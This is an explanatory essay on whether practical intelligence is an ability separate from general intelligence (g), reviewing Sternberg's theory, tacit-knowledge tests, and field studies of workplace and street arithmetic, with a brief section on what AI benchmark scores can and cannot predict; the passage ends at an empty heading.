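# Test intelligence and practical intelligence in people and in AI systems

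## Academic problems, practical problems and Sternberg's theory

Analytical intelligence, also called academic intelligence, is the ability to solve well-defined problems that have one right answer, like those on intelligence tests and school exams. Practical intelligence is, roughly, the ability to cope with the problems of ordinary life and work, such as running a shop or keeping the peace in an office. Since the 1970s psychologists have disagreed about whether these are two abilities or one. The American psychologist Robert Sternberg has made the best-known case for two, while Linda Gottfredson and other researchers hold that one general ability accounts for most of both. The disagreement now extends to artificial intelligence, because AI systems score very high on exam-like questions but nobody can tell from those scores how well the systems will do at real work.

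### What an intelligence test measures

Alfred Binet and Théodore Simon built the first intelligence test in the early 1900s to find children who would fail at school without special help. The best-known modern tests, the Wechsler scales and the Stanford-Binet, mix many kinds of question. *Intelligence*, a 1996 report by Neisser, Boodoo and colleagues for the American Psychological Association, gives typical examples, such as explaining the meanings of words, completing a series of pictures, or picking out the word that does not belong with the others. Some tests use only one kind of question, such as the visual-pattern puzzles in Raven's Progressive Matrices. Testers usually convert the total to a scale with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15 (a measure of how widely scores spread), so that about 95% of people score between 70 and 130. This score is called an "IQ", a name left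 over from an older formula.

Nearly all the evidence about such tests comes as correlations. A correlation, written r, measures how closely two sets of scores go together. At 0 the scores are unrelated, and at 1 or −1 either score predicts the other perfectly. The square of r gives the share of the variation in one set that the other predicts. IQ and school grades, for instance, correlate at about .50, so IQ predicts about a quarter of the variation in grades (.50 × .50 = .25). The rest depends on persistence, interest, teaching and much else. If the relation is a straight line, pupils with an IQ of 130, two standard deviations above the mean, will on average have grades one standard deviation above the mean, but their grades will still spread about 87% as widely as those of all pupils. A correlation of .50 is therefore useful to a college that sorts thousands of applicants, but it is a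 poor guide to how any one applicant will do.

People who do well on one part of an intelligence test tend to do well on the other parts, even when the parts look nothing alike. Charles Spearman, the British psychologist who first studied this pattern, showed that when all the correlations in a set of tests are positive, one can attribute part of the variation on every test to a single general factor, g. According to Gottfredson (2008), in *Of what value is intelligence?*, researchers now derive g with factor analysis, a technique that finds a few dimensions behind many correlations. A first analysis yields a handful of broad abilities, such as processing speed or general memory. These abilities also correlate with one another, so a second analysis puts a single factor above them. That factor typically accounts for more of what the tests have in common than all the other factors combined.

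Researchers still disagree about what g is. Spearman thought of it as a kind of mental energy, and later writers have described it as abstract reasoning ability, the speed of neural processing, or just a statistical regularity. Neisser and colleagues point out that a hierarchy with g at the top is consistent with one underlying cause but does not prove it, since schooling, for example, could also raise different abilities together.

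Psychologists judge the quality of a test by several kinds of validity. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability its makers say it measures. Criterion validity is how well the score predicts an outcome outside the test, such as performance at work. A test can have criterion validity even if nobody understands what it measures; Gottfredson compares it to a car that gets the driver there, whatever goes on under the bonnet. Incremental validity is how much a test adds to a prediction that other measures already make. If IQ alone predicts 25% of the variation in supervisors' ratings, and IQ and a second test together predict 29%, the second test adds four percentage points, however well it predicts the ratings by itself.

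Range restriction is the weakening of a correlation when researchers study only people within a narrow band of ability. If every student at a selective university has a high IQ, the small differences between their IQs cannot predict much. Researchers can correct for this, and in one study of 147 college students the correction raised a correlation with intelligence scores from .26 to .37. The problem matters for claims that practical skill has little to do with IQ, because many of the people studied are undergraduates, managers or military officers, whom schools and employers had already selected partly for their ability.

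### Two kinds of problem

In 1976 the cognitive psychologist Ulric Neisser, who chaired the 1996 task force, distinguished academic intelligence from intelligence in natural settings. Sternberg and his colleague Richard Wagner developed this distinction into a list of differences between academic and practical problems. *Tacit Knowledge and Practical Intelligence* (Hedlund, Antonakis and Sternberg, 2002), a review for the US Army, lists seven features of each kind of problem.

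| | Academic problems | Practical problems |
|---|---|---|
| Formulation | Someone else has formulated the problem | The person must formulate or reformulate it |
| Definition | Clear | Poor |
| Information | Complete | Part of what the solution needs is missing |
| Answers | One correct answer | Several acceptable answers, each with drawbacks |
| Methods | One way to the answer | Several ways to an answer |
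| Experience | Detached from ordinary experience | Part of everyday experience |
| Interest | Little or none in itself | Personal |

These are tendencies, and many problems have features of both kinds. An essay exam is an academic problem with many good answers. A tax return has more or less one correct answer, as academic problems usually do, but it matters a good deal to the person filling it in. Whether a problem is interesting or relates to experience also depends on who faces it. A question about crop rotation is practical for a farmer but academic for most schoolchildren.

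Suppose two employees have fallen out over a shared bonus. A test writer can turn this into an academic arithmetic problem. The bonus is $900, one employee worked 20 hours and the other 25, and they share it in proportion to hours. How much does each get? The only correct answer is $400 and $500.

A situational judgment test is closer to real life. It describes a situation at work and asks the candidate to choose or rate possible responses. Hedlund and colleagues mention an item in which a manager has to deal with a dispute between two subordinates. The manager could see each of them alone to hear both sides, or bring them together to air their grievances. But even here, the test writer has already noticed the dispute, described it, and listed things the manager might do.

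In a real office the manager may notice only that a report is late. Perhaps the two have quarrelled, one of them has too much work, or nobody settled whose job the report was. The people who know have reasons to slant their accounts. If the bonus does turn out to be the trouble, splitting it by hours may be fair but still insult whoever did the harder part, and moving one of them to another team would end the quarrel but slow down the work. The manager may not know for months whether the decision was good, and by then so much else will have changed that it may be impossible to tell.

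Such differences make it reasonable to suspect that academic and practical problems call on two abilities, but they don't establish it. Hedlund and colleagues find it "no surprise", given the differences, that people who are good at one kind of problem may not be good at the other. But vocabulary questions and pattern puzzles also differ in almost every visible respect, and people who do well on one tend to do well on the other. To establish two abilities, someone has to measure the same people on academic and practical problems and look at the correlation.

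### The triarchic theory

In 1985 Sternberg set out the triarchic theory, which divides intelligence into analytical, creative and practical abilities. He holds that conventional tests mainly measure analytical ability. In *Speculations on the Role of Successful Intelligence in Solving Contemporary World Problems*, Sternberg (2018) writes that people use creative thinking to come up with ideas, analytical thinking to judge whether the ideas are good, and practical thinking to carry them out and persuade others of their value. By then he had added wisdom, the use of all three abilities for a common good.

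In Sternberg's theory, all the abilities use the same mental processes, which he calls components. Metacomponents are the executive processes a person uses to recognise that a problem exists, define it, represent it mentally, choose a strategy, monitor progress and evaluate the result. People use performance components to solve the problem and knowledge-acquisition components to learn. Learning includes separating relevant from irrelevant information, combining the relevant pieces into an interpretation, and relating it to what one already knows.

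Neisser's distinction and the list of metacomponents together give a plausible reason why a test of set questions would miss part of what practical problems demand. The writer of the arithmetic question about the bonus had already recognised and defined the problem, and the answer key provides the final evaluation. The manager has to do all three, and could fail at the first by never noticing the quarrel.

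The shared components also create a problem for the theory. If academic and practical problems require the same processes, we would expect people who use them well on tests to use them well elsewhere too, at least to some extent. In *Academic and practical intelligence*, a paper that Sternberg co-wrote, Grigorenko and colleagues reply that the people who apply a set of processes well in one context may not be the ones who apply them well in another. This is certainly possible, since a lawyer may plan a trial superbly and a house move badly. But the reply does not specify how large the gap should be. The theory is therefore harder to refute than it first looks, because a modest positive correlation between analytical and practical tests fits it about as well as a correlation of zero.

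Practical intelligence is formally defined as the ability to find the best fit between oneself and one's surroundings, in pursuit of goals one personally values, by adapting to the surroundings, shaping them or selecting new ones. The manager with the quarrelling employees adapts by changing how he or she hands out work, so that the two seldom need each other. Redividing the jobs or rewriting the bonus rules would be shaping, and looking for a different post would be selection. According to Sternberg, people differ in how well they do each of the three and in how well they judge which one a situation calls for.

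Because Sternberg's definition refers to personally valued goals, a clerk who wants free evenings and arranges the job to get them may have more practical intelligence than a colleague who wins promotion. Researchers often have to use salary or rank as the sign of practical success, and they are then measuring something narrower than the ability Sternberg defined.

### Tacit knowledge

Practical intelligence is broad and hard to test, and Sternberg's group has mostly studied one aspect of it, tacit knowledge. This is know-how that guides what people do. They pick it up from experience, are seldom taught it, and often find it hard to put into words. Researchers estimate how much of it a person has by asking the person to rate possible responses to described situations, then comparing those ratings with a standard, usually the ratings of experts.

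Hedlund and colleagues open with the example of a US Army company commander whose superior was a micromanager. The commander had watched one colleague constantly take routine matters to the superior and lose his command after twelve months. Another colleague sought chances to brief the superior, who responded with probing questions about details. So the commander handled nearly everything at his own level. He took only two problems to the superior, a lieutenant's marital trouble and a gang among the soldiers, because he could not handle them himself.

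The story has the three features by which Sternberg and his colleagues define tacit knowledge. First, people acquire it with little support from others. No instructor told the commander what to conclude, and another officer in the same battalion might have drawn the wrong lesson or none. Second, it is procedural, meaning that it concerns what to do in a given kind of situation, and Sternberg represents it as a series of if-then rules. The commander's rules might be "if the problem is routine, solve it without reporting it" and "if it is serious and you can't solve it yourself, report it at once." Third, it serves the person's own goals, in this case running the company without interference. The same rules would be useless or harmful under a superior who liked to hear about everything.

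The term "tacit knowledge" goes back to Michael Polanyi, a Hungarian-born chemist turned philosopher, who wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell." A person can pick out a familiar face among a thousand and still be unable to say how. Polanyi thought that all knowledge, including the explicit knowledge of science, rests on something of this kind. Sternberg's notion is more modest, since it includes knowledge that people haven't put into words but could. The commander, for example, could explain his lesson once somebody asked. The difference matters for measurement because a researcher can collect such lessons by interview and turn them into test questions, whereas a person who recognises a face can report only that it is familiar.

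### The case for one general ability

Gottfredson argues that g is a general tool, not a narrow academic ability, and that people use it to learn, reason, and spot and solve problems with almost any kind of content. On this view, how well a test item measures g depends on the complexity of the information a person has to process, not on how the question looks. Complexity grows with the amount of information to combine, irrelevant information, uncertainty, ambiguity and the number of inferences required.

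Several of these features are on Sternberg's list of practical features, or close to it. A poorly defined problem with missing information is full of uncertainty and takes many inferences to solve. Sternberg treats such features as signs of a different kind of problem that draws on a different ability, while Gottfredson treats them as signs of a harder problem that draws more heavily on the same ability. If Gottfredson is right, IQ should predict performance better as real tasks become messier and more complex, but if practical problems draw on a largely separate ability, IQ should predict performance less well as they do.

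Everyday observation seems to support Sternberg, since most people can name someone who is academically gifted but manages daily life badly. Warne (2020), in *Practical Intelligence Is a Real Ability, Separate from General Intelligence* (the title states what Warne regards as a myth), replies that people remember the absent-minded professor because such foolishness in a clever person is surprising, while they don't notice clever people who manage daily life well. Hambrick, Burgoyne and Altmann (2020) also question the boundary between academic and practical intelligence, arguing that all intelligent behaviour can be viewed as problem solving and that the ability to solve problems is the essence of intelligence.

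The two sides partly agree. Grigorenko and colleagues accept that analytical intelligence predicts performance to some degree in a variety of situations, and they do not want tests of practical intelligence to replace conventional ones. Gottfredson accepts that high g does not guarantee success and that traits such as conscientiousness also matter. They disagree about whether there is a second mental *ability* comparable in breadth to g. In *Dissecting practical intelligence theory*, Gottfredson (2003) examines the claim by Sternberg and his colleagues that a general factor of practical intelligence exists, separate from g, and predicts success at least as well. She concludes that the evidence "collapses" on close examination, and that studies of tacit knowledge in five occupations could not have displaced g whatever they had found.

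That last point matters even if all the studies are sound. A sales representative who knows how to handle customers may simply have learned the job. To show a general practical ability, researchers would need to find that people who pick up the unwritten rules quickly in one setting also do so in others, and that IQ does not explain why. *Practical Intelligence* (Sternberg, 2019) adds information technology and policing to the list of occupations, but a separate test for each occupation does not by itself show that one general ability underlies them all. The 1996 task force had been more favorable to the theory. It judged that the results so far tended to support the distinction, while noting that it had critics. Sternberg was one of the task force's eleven members, all of whom endorsed the report.

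### The same question about AI systems

Developers compare AI systems on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Most benchmarks consist of academic problems in Neisser's sense, largely because a computer can easily mark thousands of answers if every question is complete and has one correct answer. A high score therefore raises the questions that psychologists ask about IQ: what ability the test measures, if any, and what the score predicts about work in which nobody has formulated the problem beforehand.

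The research on people cannot answer either question for machines. Any link between IQ and working life was found among people, who all bring years of everyday experience to the test and the job. An AI system learns mostly from text, and people may never have written down the sort of thing the company commander knew. *Defining Intelligence*, a paper that compares human and artificial intelligence, treats the results of current training and testing as evidence of "artificial achievement" or expertise rather than of intelligence. It proposes a discipline of "AI metrics" that would hold benchmarks to the standards of reliability and validity that psychologists apply to tests. It also describes artificial general intelligence as the variance that the performances of different AI systems share, which amounts to a g for machines. If researchers extracted such a factor from benchmarks of set questions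 alone, it would show that systems good at some set questions are good at others, but not how they would handle the late report and the two employees who are not speaking.

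## Observations of people who calculate well at work and poorly on tests

From the late 1970s, a few psychologists and anthropologists went to dairies, supermarkets and street markets to watch people calculate, and then gave them arithmetic or intelligence tests. They repeatedly found people who calculated quickly and accurately on the job but did badly on the tests, or whose test scores had no visible connection with how well they worked. Sternberg and his colleagues cite these studies as evidence that practical intelligence is distinct from academic intelligence. The studies undermine the idea that anyone who can do a sum in one place can do it anywhere. They are much weaker evidence for two separate general abilities, partly because most were tiny and partly because of what the researchers compared.

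### Dairy workers and grocery shoppers

Scribner (1984), in *Cognitive Studies of Work*, reported on a milk-processing plant with about 300 employees in a large American city. Scribner objected that laboratory research treated problem solving as an end in itself, done by a person alone with a puzzle, whereas people at work solve problems to get something else done and use whatever is available. The team therefore first watched employees at their normal jobs, then built simulations in which they could vary the conditions, and finally ran standard laboratory experiments. The panel had 35 workers, ten to twelve from each occupation. In each simulation, workers who did the job being simulated counted as experts and the others as novices. For some tasks the team also tested 24 ninth-grade students.

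In the best-known task, assemblers put together milk orders in the warehouse. Suppose a case holds 16 quarts and the order is for one case less six quarts. An assembler who follows the order literally takes six quarts out of a full case. But if a case with eight quarts in it is nearby, adding two gives the same ten quarts for a third of the lifting. To see this, the assembler has to convert both the order and the partly filled case to quarts and compare how many quarts each method moves. The next line of the order may be for pints, and a case holds a different number of those.

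According to Grigorenko and colleagues' summary, the assemblers were the least educated workers in the plant, but they did these conversions in their heads and routinely beat the better-educated office staff who stood in when an assembler was away. How well they filled orders was unrelated to their school grades, arithmetic scores or intelligence-test scores.

That last finding is weaker than it sounds if it rests on a dozen people. In a group of twelve, a correlation has to reach about .58 to be distinguishable from chance, so a study of that size would usually miss a true correlation of .50, which is as large as that between IQ and school grades. The office staff were also at a disadvantage unrelated to ability, since they filled orders only occasionally.

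Jean Lave, Michael Murtaugh and Olivia de la Rocha studied 25 grocery shoppers in California when shops did not routinely post the price per ounce. The shoppers wanted the cheapest way to buy a product that came in several sizes, but good shoppers rarely worked out unit prices. If a 12-ounce jar costs $1.80 and a 24-ounce jar costs $3.40, dividing gives 15 cents an ounce for the small jar and a little over 14 for the large one, but it is easier to notice that two small jars would cost $3.60. The shoppers' arithmetic was right about 98% of the time in the shop, but they averaged 59% on a written test of similar arithmetic. Test scores were unrelated to how well a person picked the best buy. In *Situationally Specific Practice*, an introduction to several such studies, Lave stressed that the same people succeed to different degrees in different contexts, and that what counts as a problem also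 varies with the situation.

The drop from 98% to 59% is striking, but the missing correlation is unsurprising. If nearly every shopper is nearly always right, there is almost no variation in success for a test score to predict. Shoppers can also drop a comparison that looks hard and choose by brand or habit, whereas a skipped test question counts as wrong. Greiffenhagen and Sharrock (2008) re-examine Lave's work in *School mathematics and its everyday other*. They credit such studies with correcting outmoded ideas about reasoning and schooling, but doubt the way researchers drew theoretical conclusions from what they observed.

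### Racetrack handicappers

The racetrack study was a more serious challenge to IQ than the research on shopping arithmetic, because its task was hard, while a defender of IQ could say that shopping arithmetic takes little intelligence. Stephen Ceci and Jeffrey Liker asked 30 men who went to the races regularly to handicap ten real races, that is, to judge the horses' chances from the published facts about them. They classed 14 of the men as experts and 16 as nonexperts. The average IQs of the two groups were almost the same, 100.8 for the experts and 99.3 for the nonexperts, and both were close to the general population's average.

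The men also judged 50 invented contests between pairs of horses. Ceci and Liker used these choices to work out statistically how each man weighed the facts. The experts combined as many as seven facts, and how much one counted depended on the others. For example, a slow finishing time matters less if the horse had to run wide around a bend. The complexity of a man's reasoning had no relation to his IQ, and *A Day at the Races* describes regular racegoers with low IQ scores who reasoned about many variables at once.

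Douglas Detterman and Kathleen Spry published a criticism in 1988, which Hambrick, Burgoyne and Oswald (2019) describe in *Domain-General Models of Expertise*. Detterman and Spry re-analysed the data for each group separately. Among the experts, men with higher IQs were somewhat better at picking the top horse (r = .35), while among the nonexperts they were somewhat worse (r = −.25). Detterman and Spry then corrected for unreliability, estimating how large the correlations would be if the measures contained no random error, and got .59 and −.42. On these figures, IQ did matter among the experts.

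Ceci and Liker replied in the same year with *Stalking the IQ-Expertise Relation: When the Critics Go Fishing*. As the title suggests, they thought their critics had searched a small data set for a correlation. The complaint is reasonable, because with 14 men, a correlation of .35 is compatible with a true value from about −.2 to .7, and the difference between the two groups could easily be chance. But the original finding of no relation rests on the same few men, so it is also compatible with a strong one. Hambrick and colleagues also say the result would need to be repeated in a larger sample.

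Even if the finding is right, the men had spent years at the track. People of average intelligence may well be able to develop a complicated skill with that much practice, and someone who believes in *g* would expect brighter people mainly to get there faster. Ceci and Liker did not measure how fast anyone learned. Racegoers are also not a random sample of men. Neuroscience News' *Men With Higher IQ More Likely to Bet on Horse Racing* describes a study of more than 15,000 Finnish men who had taken an IQ test during military service. Those with higher numerical scores were more likely to bet on horses and chose more complex bets, though the study concerns who takes up betting, not who is good at it.

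The follow-up is in some ways more informative than the original. In *A day at the stock market*, Ceci, Rosenblum and de Bruyn concluded that people do not apply such knowledge to an unfamiliar situation until someone shows them how the two situations are alike. Picking winners is a practical skill, far removed from schoolwork. If practical intelligence is a general ability, people this good at weighing seven facts about horses might be expected to do well on a similar problem about shares, even without being told of the similarity.

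### Five street vendors in Brazil

*Mathematics in the streets and in schools* (1985), by Terezinha Nunes Carraher, David Carraher and Analúcia Schliemann, compared how the same children calculated at work and on a test, whereas the dairy and racetrack studies compared people with one another. It described five children, with an average age of 11, who sold fruit and snacks on the streets of Recife. An interviewer acted as a customer, asked what various purchases would cost and how much change was due, and let the child explain. Later the interviewer gave the same child a formal test of word problems and bare sums that used the same or similar numbers.

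On the street the children answered 98% of the questions correctly. They got 74% of the word problems right and 37% of the sums given without context. One boy, asked for the price of ten coconuts at 35 cruzeiros each, knew that three cost 105. He added 105 for each further three coconuts, reaching 315 for nine, then added 35 for the tenth to get 350. This is slower than writing a zero after the 35, as a schoolchild would, but he understood each step and was unlikely to end up with an absurd answer. On the formal test the children tried to follow the written procedures they had learned at school, often lost track of the steps, and did not notice when the result made no sense.

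Nunes Carraher and colleagues concluded that the same person may solve a problem formally at one time and informally at another. This matters for Sternberg's theory because it puts the division between practical and academic thinking inside each child, rather than between practical children and academic ones. Each of the five children had two sets of methods, and the way a question was put determined which set they used.

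The study tested only five children, though the differences are so large that chance is an unlikely explanation. The children might have done worse on the formal test because they took it second and were bored, or because they were warier of an examiner than of a customer. Other work in Brazil also found some overlap between the two kinds of arithmetic. Geoffrey Saxe, in *Candy Selling and Math Learning* (1988), found that child candy sellers used some of their street methods on school problems, and that those who went to school made limited use of school mathematics when selling.

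### Undercover purchases in Kolkata and Delhi

For forty years, most of the evidence on street arithmetic came from samples like these. In *Children's arithmetic skills do not transfer between applied and academic mathematics*, Banerjee, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2025) tested 1,436 children who worked in markets in Kolkata and Delhi, and 471 children at nearby schools who had no experience of selling.

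The researchers sent pairs of assistants, dressed as ordinary customers, to the stalls. An assistant would ask for odd amounts of two goods, because a child might know the price of a kilo or half a kilo by heart. In one example, the assistant asks for 800 grams of potatoes at 20 rupees a kilo (16 rupees) and 1.4 kilos of onions at 15 rupees a kilo (21 rupees). The assistant hands over a 200-rupee note for the 37-rupee total and should get 163 back. The child has to do two multiplications, an addition and a subtraction, and remember the intermediate results while serving a customer. If the total was wrong, the assistant said something like "Are you sure?" and the child could try again.

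In Kolkata, where the researchers tested 201 working children, between 95% and 98% got each of three such sales right by the second try. The assistants then revealed who they were and gave the children a standard Indian school test. Only 32% could divide a three-digit number by a single digit, and 54% could solve two problems that involved subtracting one two-digit number from another. Most had attended the relevant lessons, since only 13% had left school before the end of the grade in which Indian schools teach division. Reading difficulties did not explain the low scores either. When the researchers read similar problems aloud, 43% solved the subtractions and 3% solved the division.

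The team repeated the study with 400 working children in Delhi and got much the same result: 96% to 99% correct in real sales, and 15% on written division. They also asked these children to work out five imaginary sales, each less like what the child had been selling that day. With the child's own goods at the usual price, 96% were right after one chance to correct themselves. With a new price, 88% were right, and with a second product at its own new price, 69%. When the sale involved two products priced in an unfamiliar way, by the piece instead of by the kilo or vice versa, 61% were right. As the sales became less familiar, more children gave up mental arithmetic and used pen and paper, from 4% with a familiar item to 41% in the last case.

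To see whether school arithmetic carries over to selling, the researchers visited 20 government schools near the Delhi markets and set up a pretend market in the classroom, with plastic goods and toy money. In a later round, with other children, they made this market more realistic. They allowed no paper, set a limit of four minutes, and matched the problems in difficulty to those at a real stall. Banerjee and colleagues also wrote a word problem meant to be familiar to both groups. A boy called Vishal goes to the market with 200 rupees and buys 450 grams of peas at 100 rupees a kilo and 200 grams of tomatoes at 90 rupees a kilo. How much has he left? (The answer is 137 rupees.)

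| Task in Delhi | Working children correct | Schoolchildren correct |
|---|---|---|
| Real sale (workers) or pretend sale with paper and no time limit (schoolchildren) | 96–99% | 51–69% |
| Five imaginary sales, paper available | 76% | 96% |
| Written division | 15% | 56% |
| Later round: real sale (workers) or pretend sale without paper, in four minutes (schoolchildren) | 85% | 10% |
| Later round: spoken subtraction and division, paper available | 45% | 59% |
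| Later round: Vishal's shopping, no paper, first try | 36% | 1% |

The schoolchildren's worksheets help explain why they did so badly without paper. On average, a child in the first Delhi round wrote down 102 numbers and 22 operations. Nearly half repeated an operation, and about a sixth relied heavily on tally marks or on counting up in ones, twos or fours. Some worked out 24 × 8 by writing 24 eight times and adding. This method can produce the right answer on paper, but a child can't use it while serving a customer. "They learned an algorithm but didn't understand it," Banerjee said in MIT News' *Study in India shows kids use different math skills at work* (2025).

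Many market children, by contrast, broke a hard calculation into easy ones. To find 11 × 43, they would multiply 43 by 10 and add 43. When they explained how they had priced their own goods, 44% described a method like this. Market children correctly answered 67% of the problems that suited such rounding and 64% of comparable problems that did not, a difference that may be due to chance. These results are thin evidence for Duflo's statement to MIT News that market children do better on problems that suit rounding.

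### Ruling out simpler explanations

The odd quantities and the 88% success rate when the researchers changed the price make it unlikely that the market children had memorised prices. The assistants recorded any help, and in the first Delhi round 2% of the children got some from others at the stall, one used a calculator, and none wrote anything down. To test whether the children tried harder when money was at stake, the researchers picked some at random and offered them 10 rupees for every correct answer in the exercises. These children did no better than those on a fixed payment. A prize scheme for the schoolchildren, with tokens they could exchange for gifts, made no clear difference either.

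Stress is harder to rule out as an explanation, because a child who expects to fail at anything that looks like school may freeze. To put working children at ease, the researchers gave some of them the market problems first, and told some that they wanted to learn how market children became so good at mental arithmetic. Children who received one or both treatments reported less stress but did no better at abstract subtraction. However, the treatments lowered stress by at most a third of a standard deviation, so children might still do better if they were thoroughly relaxed.

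The researchers also suggested to some working children that they imagine a sum presented without context as a purchase, and to others that they round the numbers, but neither hint helped. This result is less encouraging than that of Ceci and colleagues, who found that people could carry their knowledge over once somebody had pointed out the similarity. Proper teaching might achieve more than a hint during an interview.

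The working children who still went to school did almost twice as well on abstract problems as those who had left, but they were no better at Vishal's shopping. Either school had taught them little that they could use in a market, or children who stay in school differ from those who leave in ways that affect only schoolwork.

### Complications

The table shows that the schoolchildren could turn a described sale into the right calculation, and did so better than the children who sold things every day. With paper and no time limit, they got 96% of the imaginary sales right, while the working children, who also had paper, averaged 76%. The schoolchildren's success fell to about 60% in the first pretend market, although they still had paper and no time limit. Banerjee and colleagues acknowledge that the excitement of the game may have distracted them. In the later round, where other schoolchildren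 had a time limit and no paper, only 10% succeeded. Much of what the schoolchildren lacked was fast mental arithmetic, which is a serious weakness at a stall but a narrower one than being unable to apply what they had learned.

The contrast for the working children is also less extreme than the headline figures. Selling vegetables requires multiplication, addition and subtraction, but hardly ever long division, so the 15% score on written division partly reflects lack of practice. Subtraction is a fairer comparison because sellers give change all day, and the gap there is still large, with about half passing the written test in both cities. But the researchers also gave children addition and multiplication problems with exactly the same numbers, once as bare sums and once about concrete things. The working children got 72% of the concrete problems and 64% of the bare sums right, while the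 schoolchildren got 73% of the concrete problems and 78% of the bare sums right. Context affected the two groups differently, as Duflo emphasised to MIT News, but only by eight and five points. The working children could still do a good deal of abstract arithmetic in their heads.

Scoring was also more generous at the stall. Indian shopkeepers commonly round prices, so in Delhi the researchers accepted answers rounded by one rupee or five. If the exact price was 35.5 rupees, they would accept 30 or 40. This makes sense for testing whether a child can do the job, but a child who answered 40 instead of 35 in a school test would get no marks.

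Finally, the researchers did not and could not assign children at random to markets or schools. Child labour is illegal in India, so there is no list of working children to sample. The team walked around markets and approached children they saw selling. About 70% agreed to take part in Kolkata and 90% in the first Delhi round. In the last round, the team excluded any child who let someone else at the stall answer a question about a price. A family with several children will presumably put the one who can calculate in charge of the money, and the study then includes that child and misses the others. Banerjee and colleagues reply that the working children's scores on written division resembled published averages for the region. In Kolkata, for instance, they scored 32% against an average of 29%, though the 29% is for rural fifth-graders and many of the working children were older. This is good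 evidence that markets do not attract children who are unusually good at school arithmetic, but they may still attract children with a knack for mental arithmetic, which the job requires. The Delhi schoolchildren had also completed, on average, a full grade more than the working children, so schooling accounts for some of their lead on written problems.

The main finding holds despite these caveats. Selection cannot explain why the same child gives correct change from a 200-rupee note and then fails at two-digit subtraction, or why the same 200 schoolchildren got 96% of the imaginary sales right but only about 60% of those in the first pretend market. Arithmetic skill can fail to carry over between market and school, in either direction.

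### Failure of transfer and separate abilities

A fall in average scores between two settings doesn't show how many abilities are involved, so it can't establish that the market children have practical intelligence and the schoolchildren academic intelligence. Suppose five children get 95, 90, 85, 80 and 75% right at the stall and, in the same order, 45, 40, 35, 30 and 25% right on a written test. Every child scores 50 percentage points lower on the test, so the skill has carried over badly. But the children rank in the same order in both settings, and the correlation between the two sets of scores is a perfect 1, as one would expect if a single ability determined who does well at both.

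Sternberg and Gottfredson disagree about whether people who do better at practical tasks also tend to do better on tests. Banerjee and colleagues report how many children in each group succeeded, not whether the better sellers were also better at school arithmetic. The real sales would have revealed little about this anyway, because almost every child succeeded at them. The dairy, supermarket and racetrack researchers did compare success on the job with test scores, but they had too few people or too little variation in success to settle the question. Sternberg's group later correlated practical knowledge with test scores in larger samples, including in Kenya and Alaska.

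A *general* practical ability would also have to carry over from one task to another, and the field studies suggest, if anything, that it doesn't. The children in Delhi became less accurate when they had to sell somebody else's goods by the piece instead of their own by the kilo. The handicappers' knowledge did not help with a new problem until someone pointed out the similarity. Grigorenko and colleagues mention Moroccan rug dealers who remembered the patterns on Oriental rugs better than Western adults did, but did worse on a more abstract memory test. These all look like skills that people build through long practice with particular materials. Neither Sternberg nor Gottfredson denies that such skills exist.

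The failures of transfer still show that a hiring test can reject people who can do the job. An employer who used the written division test to hire stallholders in Delhi would have turned away 85% of the working children, though nearly all of them could already price two vegetables and give the right change.

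## Tests of tacit knowledge and the dispute over them

A written test of practical knowledge avoids the two main weaknesses of the field studies, small samples and tasks at which almost nobody failed. Researchers can give it to hundreds of people, whose scores vary enough to correlate with IQ, pay or a superior's ratings. Sternberg and Wagner published results from such tests in 1985, and tests of this type have since supplied much of the evidence that practical intelligence is a separate ability. They predict success at work, though often only weakly. It is far more doubtful that they measure a second general ability, and some of the evidence hardest to reconcile with that claim comes from Sternberg's own group.

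### Building a test

Hedlund, Horvath and colleagues (1998), in *Tacit Knowledge in Military Leadership*, built tests for US Army officers. They made separate versions for the leaders of platoons, companies and battalions, because a lesson that helps someone lead a platoon may not help the commander of a 700-soldier battalion.

The researchers first asked 81 officers to tell a story about an experience that taught them something important about leadership. A panel of military experts read summaries of the stories and kept the lessons that counted as tacit knowledge and concerned leading people rather than tactics. A larger group of officers then rated these lessons, and the researchers picked the ones whose ratings best separated experienced officers from novices. They turned each chosen lesson into a scenario with 5 to 15 possible responses, which they revised after talking to officers who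 had recently held the job.

In one scenario for company commanders, the battalion commander hates bad news and takes out his anger on whoever brings it. The candidate rates several responses from 1 (extremely bad) to 9 (extremely good), including talking to the battalion commander about his behaviour, briefing him every day or two, bringing a solution with each problem, and telling him as little as possible. The company commander with the micromanaging superior, described earlier, more or less took the last approach, and it worked. It might have been a disaster with another superior, and the scenario does not give enough detail to tell which sort this one is.

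Nobody can look up or calculate the right rating, so the researchers used the average ratings of experts as the standard. They chose 50 officers for the platoon version, 29 for the company version and 59 for the battalion version, all of whom the Army's promotion and selection system had already singled out. A good score therefore means that the candidate agrees with officers the Army has rewarded, so the test measures whatever the Army promotes officers for, whether that is sound judgment or pleasing their superiors.

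The researchers kept the lessons that separated veterans from novices, so they could expect veterans to do better on the finished test. When higher ranks score higher, that is partly because of how the researchers built the test.

### Scoring a test

The basic score is the distance between the candidate's ratings and the experts' average ratings. The researchers square the difference for each response and add up the squares, so a lower total is better. Suppose two candidates, Anna and Ben, rate four responses to the same scenario.

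| Response | Experts' average | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 7 | 9 |
| B | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| D | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Squared distance from the experts | | 3 | 7 |

Anna is off by one point on three responses, so her distance is 1 + 1 + 0 + 1 = 3. Ben's is 1 + 1 + 4 + 1 = 7. Yet Ben puts the responses in the same order as the experts (A, C, B, D), while Anna rates D above B. Ben's ratings also correlate slightly better with the experts' (.98 against .94). His score is worse because he tends to use the ends of the scale.

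Hedlund and colleagues corrected for this problem by dividing each person's total by the standard deviation of that person's ratings. Ben's ratings have a standard deviation of 4.1 and Anna's 2.4, so their scores become 1.7 and 1.3. The gap shrinks, but Ben is still behind, because squared distances tend to grow with the square of the spread and dividing by the spread removes only part of the effect. Dividing by its square would give Ben .42 and Anna .53, putting Ben ahead, so who appears to have more tacit knowledge depends on which of two reasonable corrections is used.

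The researchers also gave less weight to responses on which the experts disagreed, which seems sensible. But neither this nor a longer test removes the effect of rating style on scores, because someone who uses extreme ratings in one scenario will probably do so in the others.

Rating style adds variation to scores that may have little to do with either IQ or know-how, which pushes the scores' correlations with other things toward zero. Even a bad test can therefore easily show a low correlation with IQ. A low correlation is evidence for a separate ability only if the test also predicts something worth predicting.

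### What the scores predict

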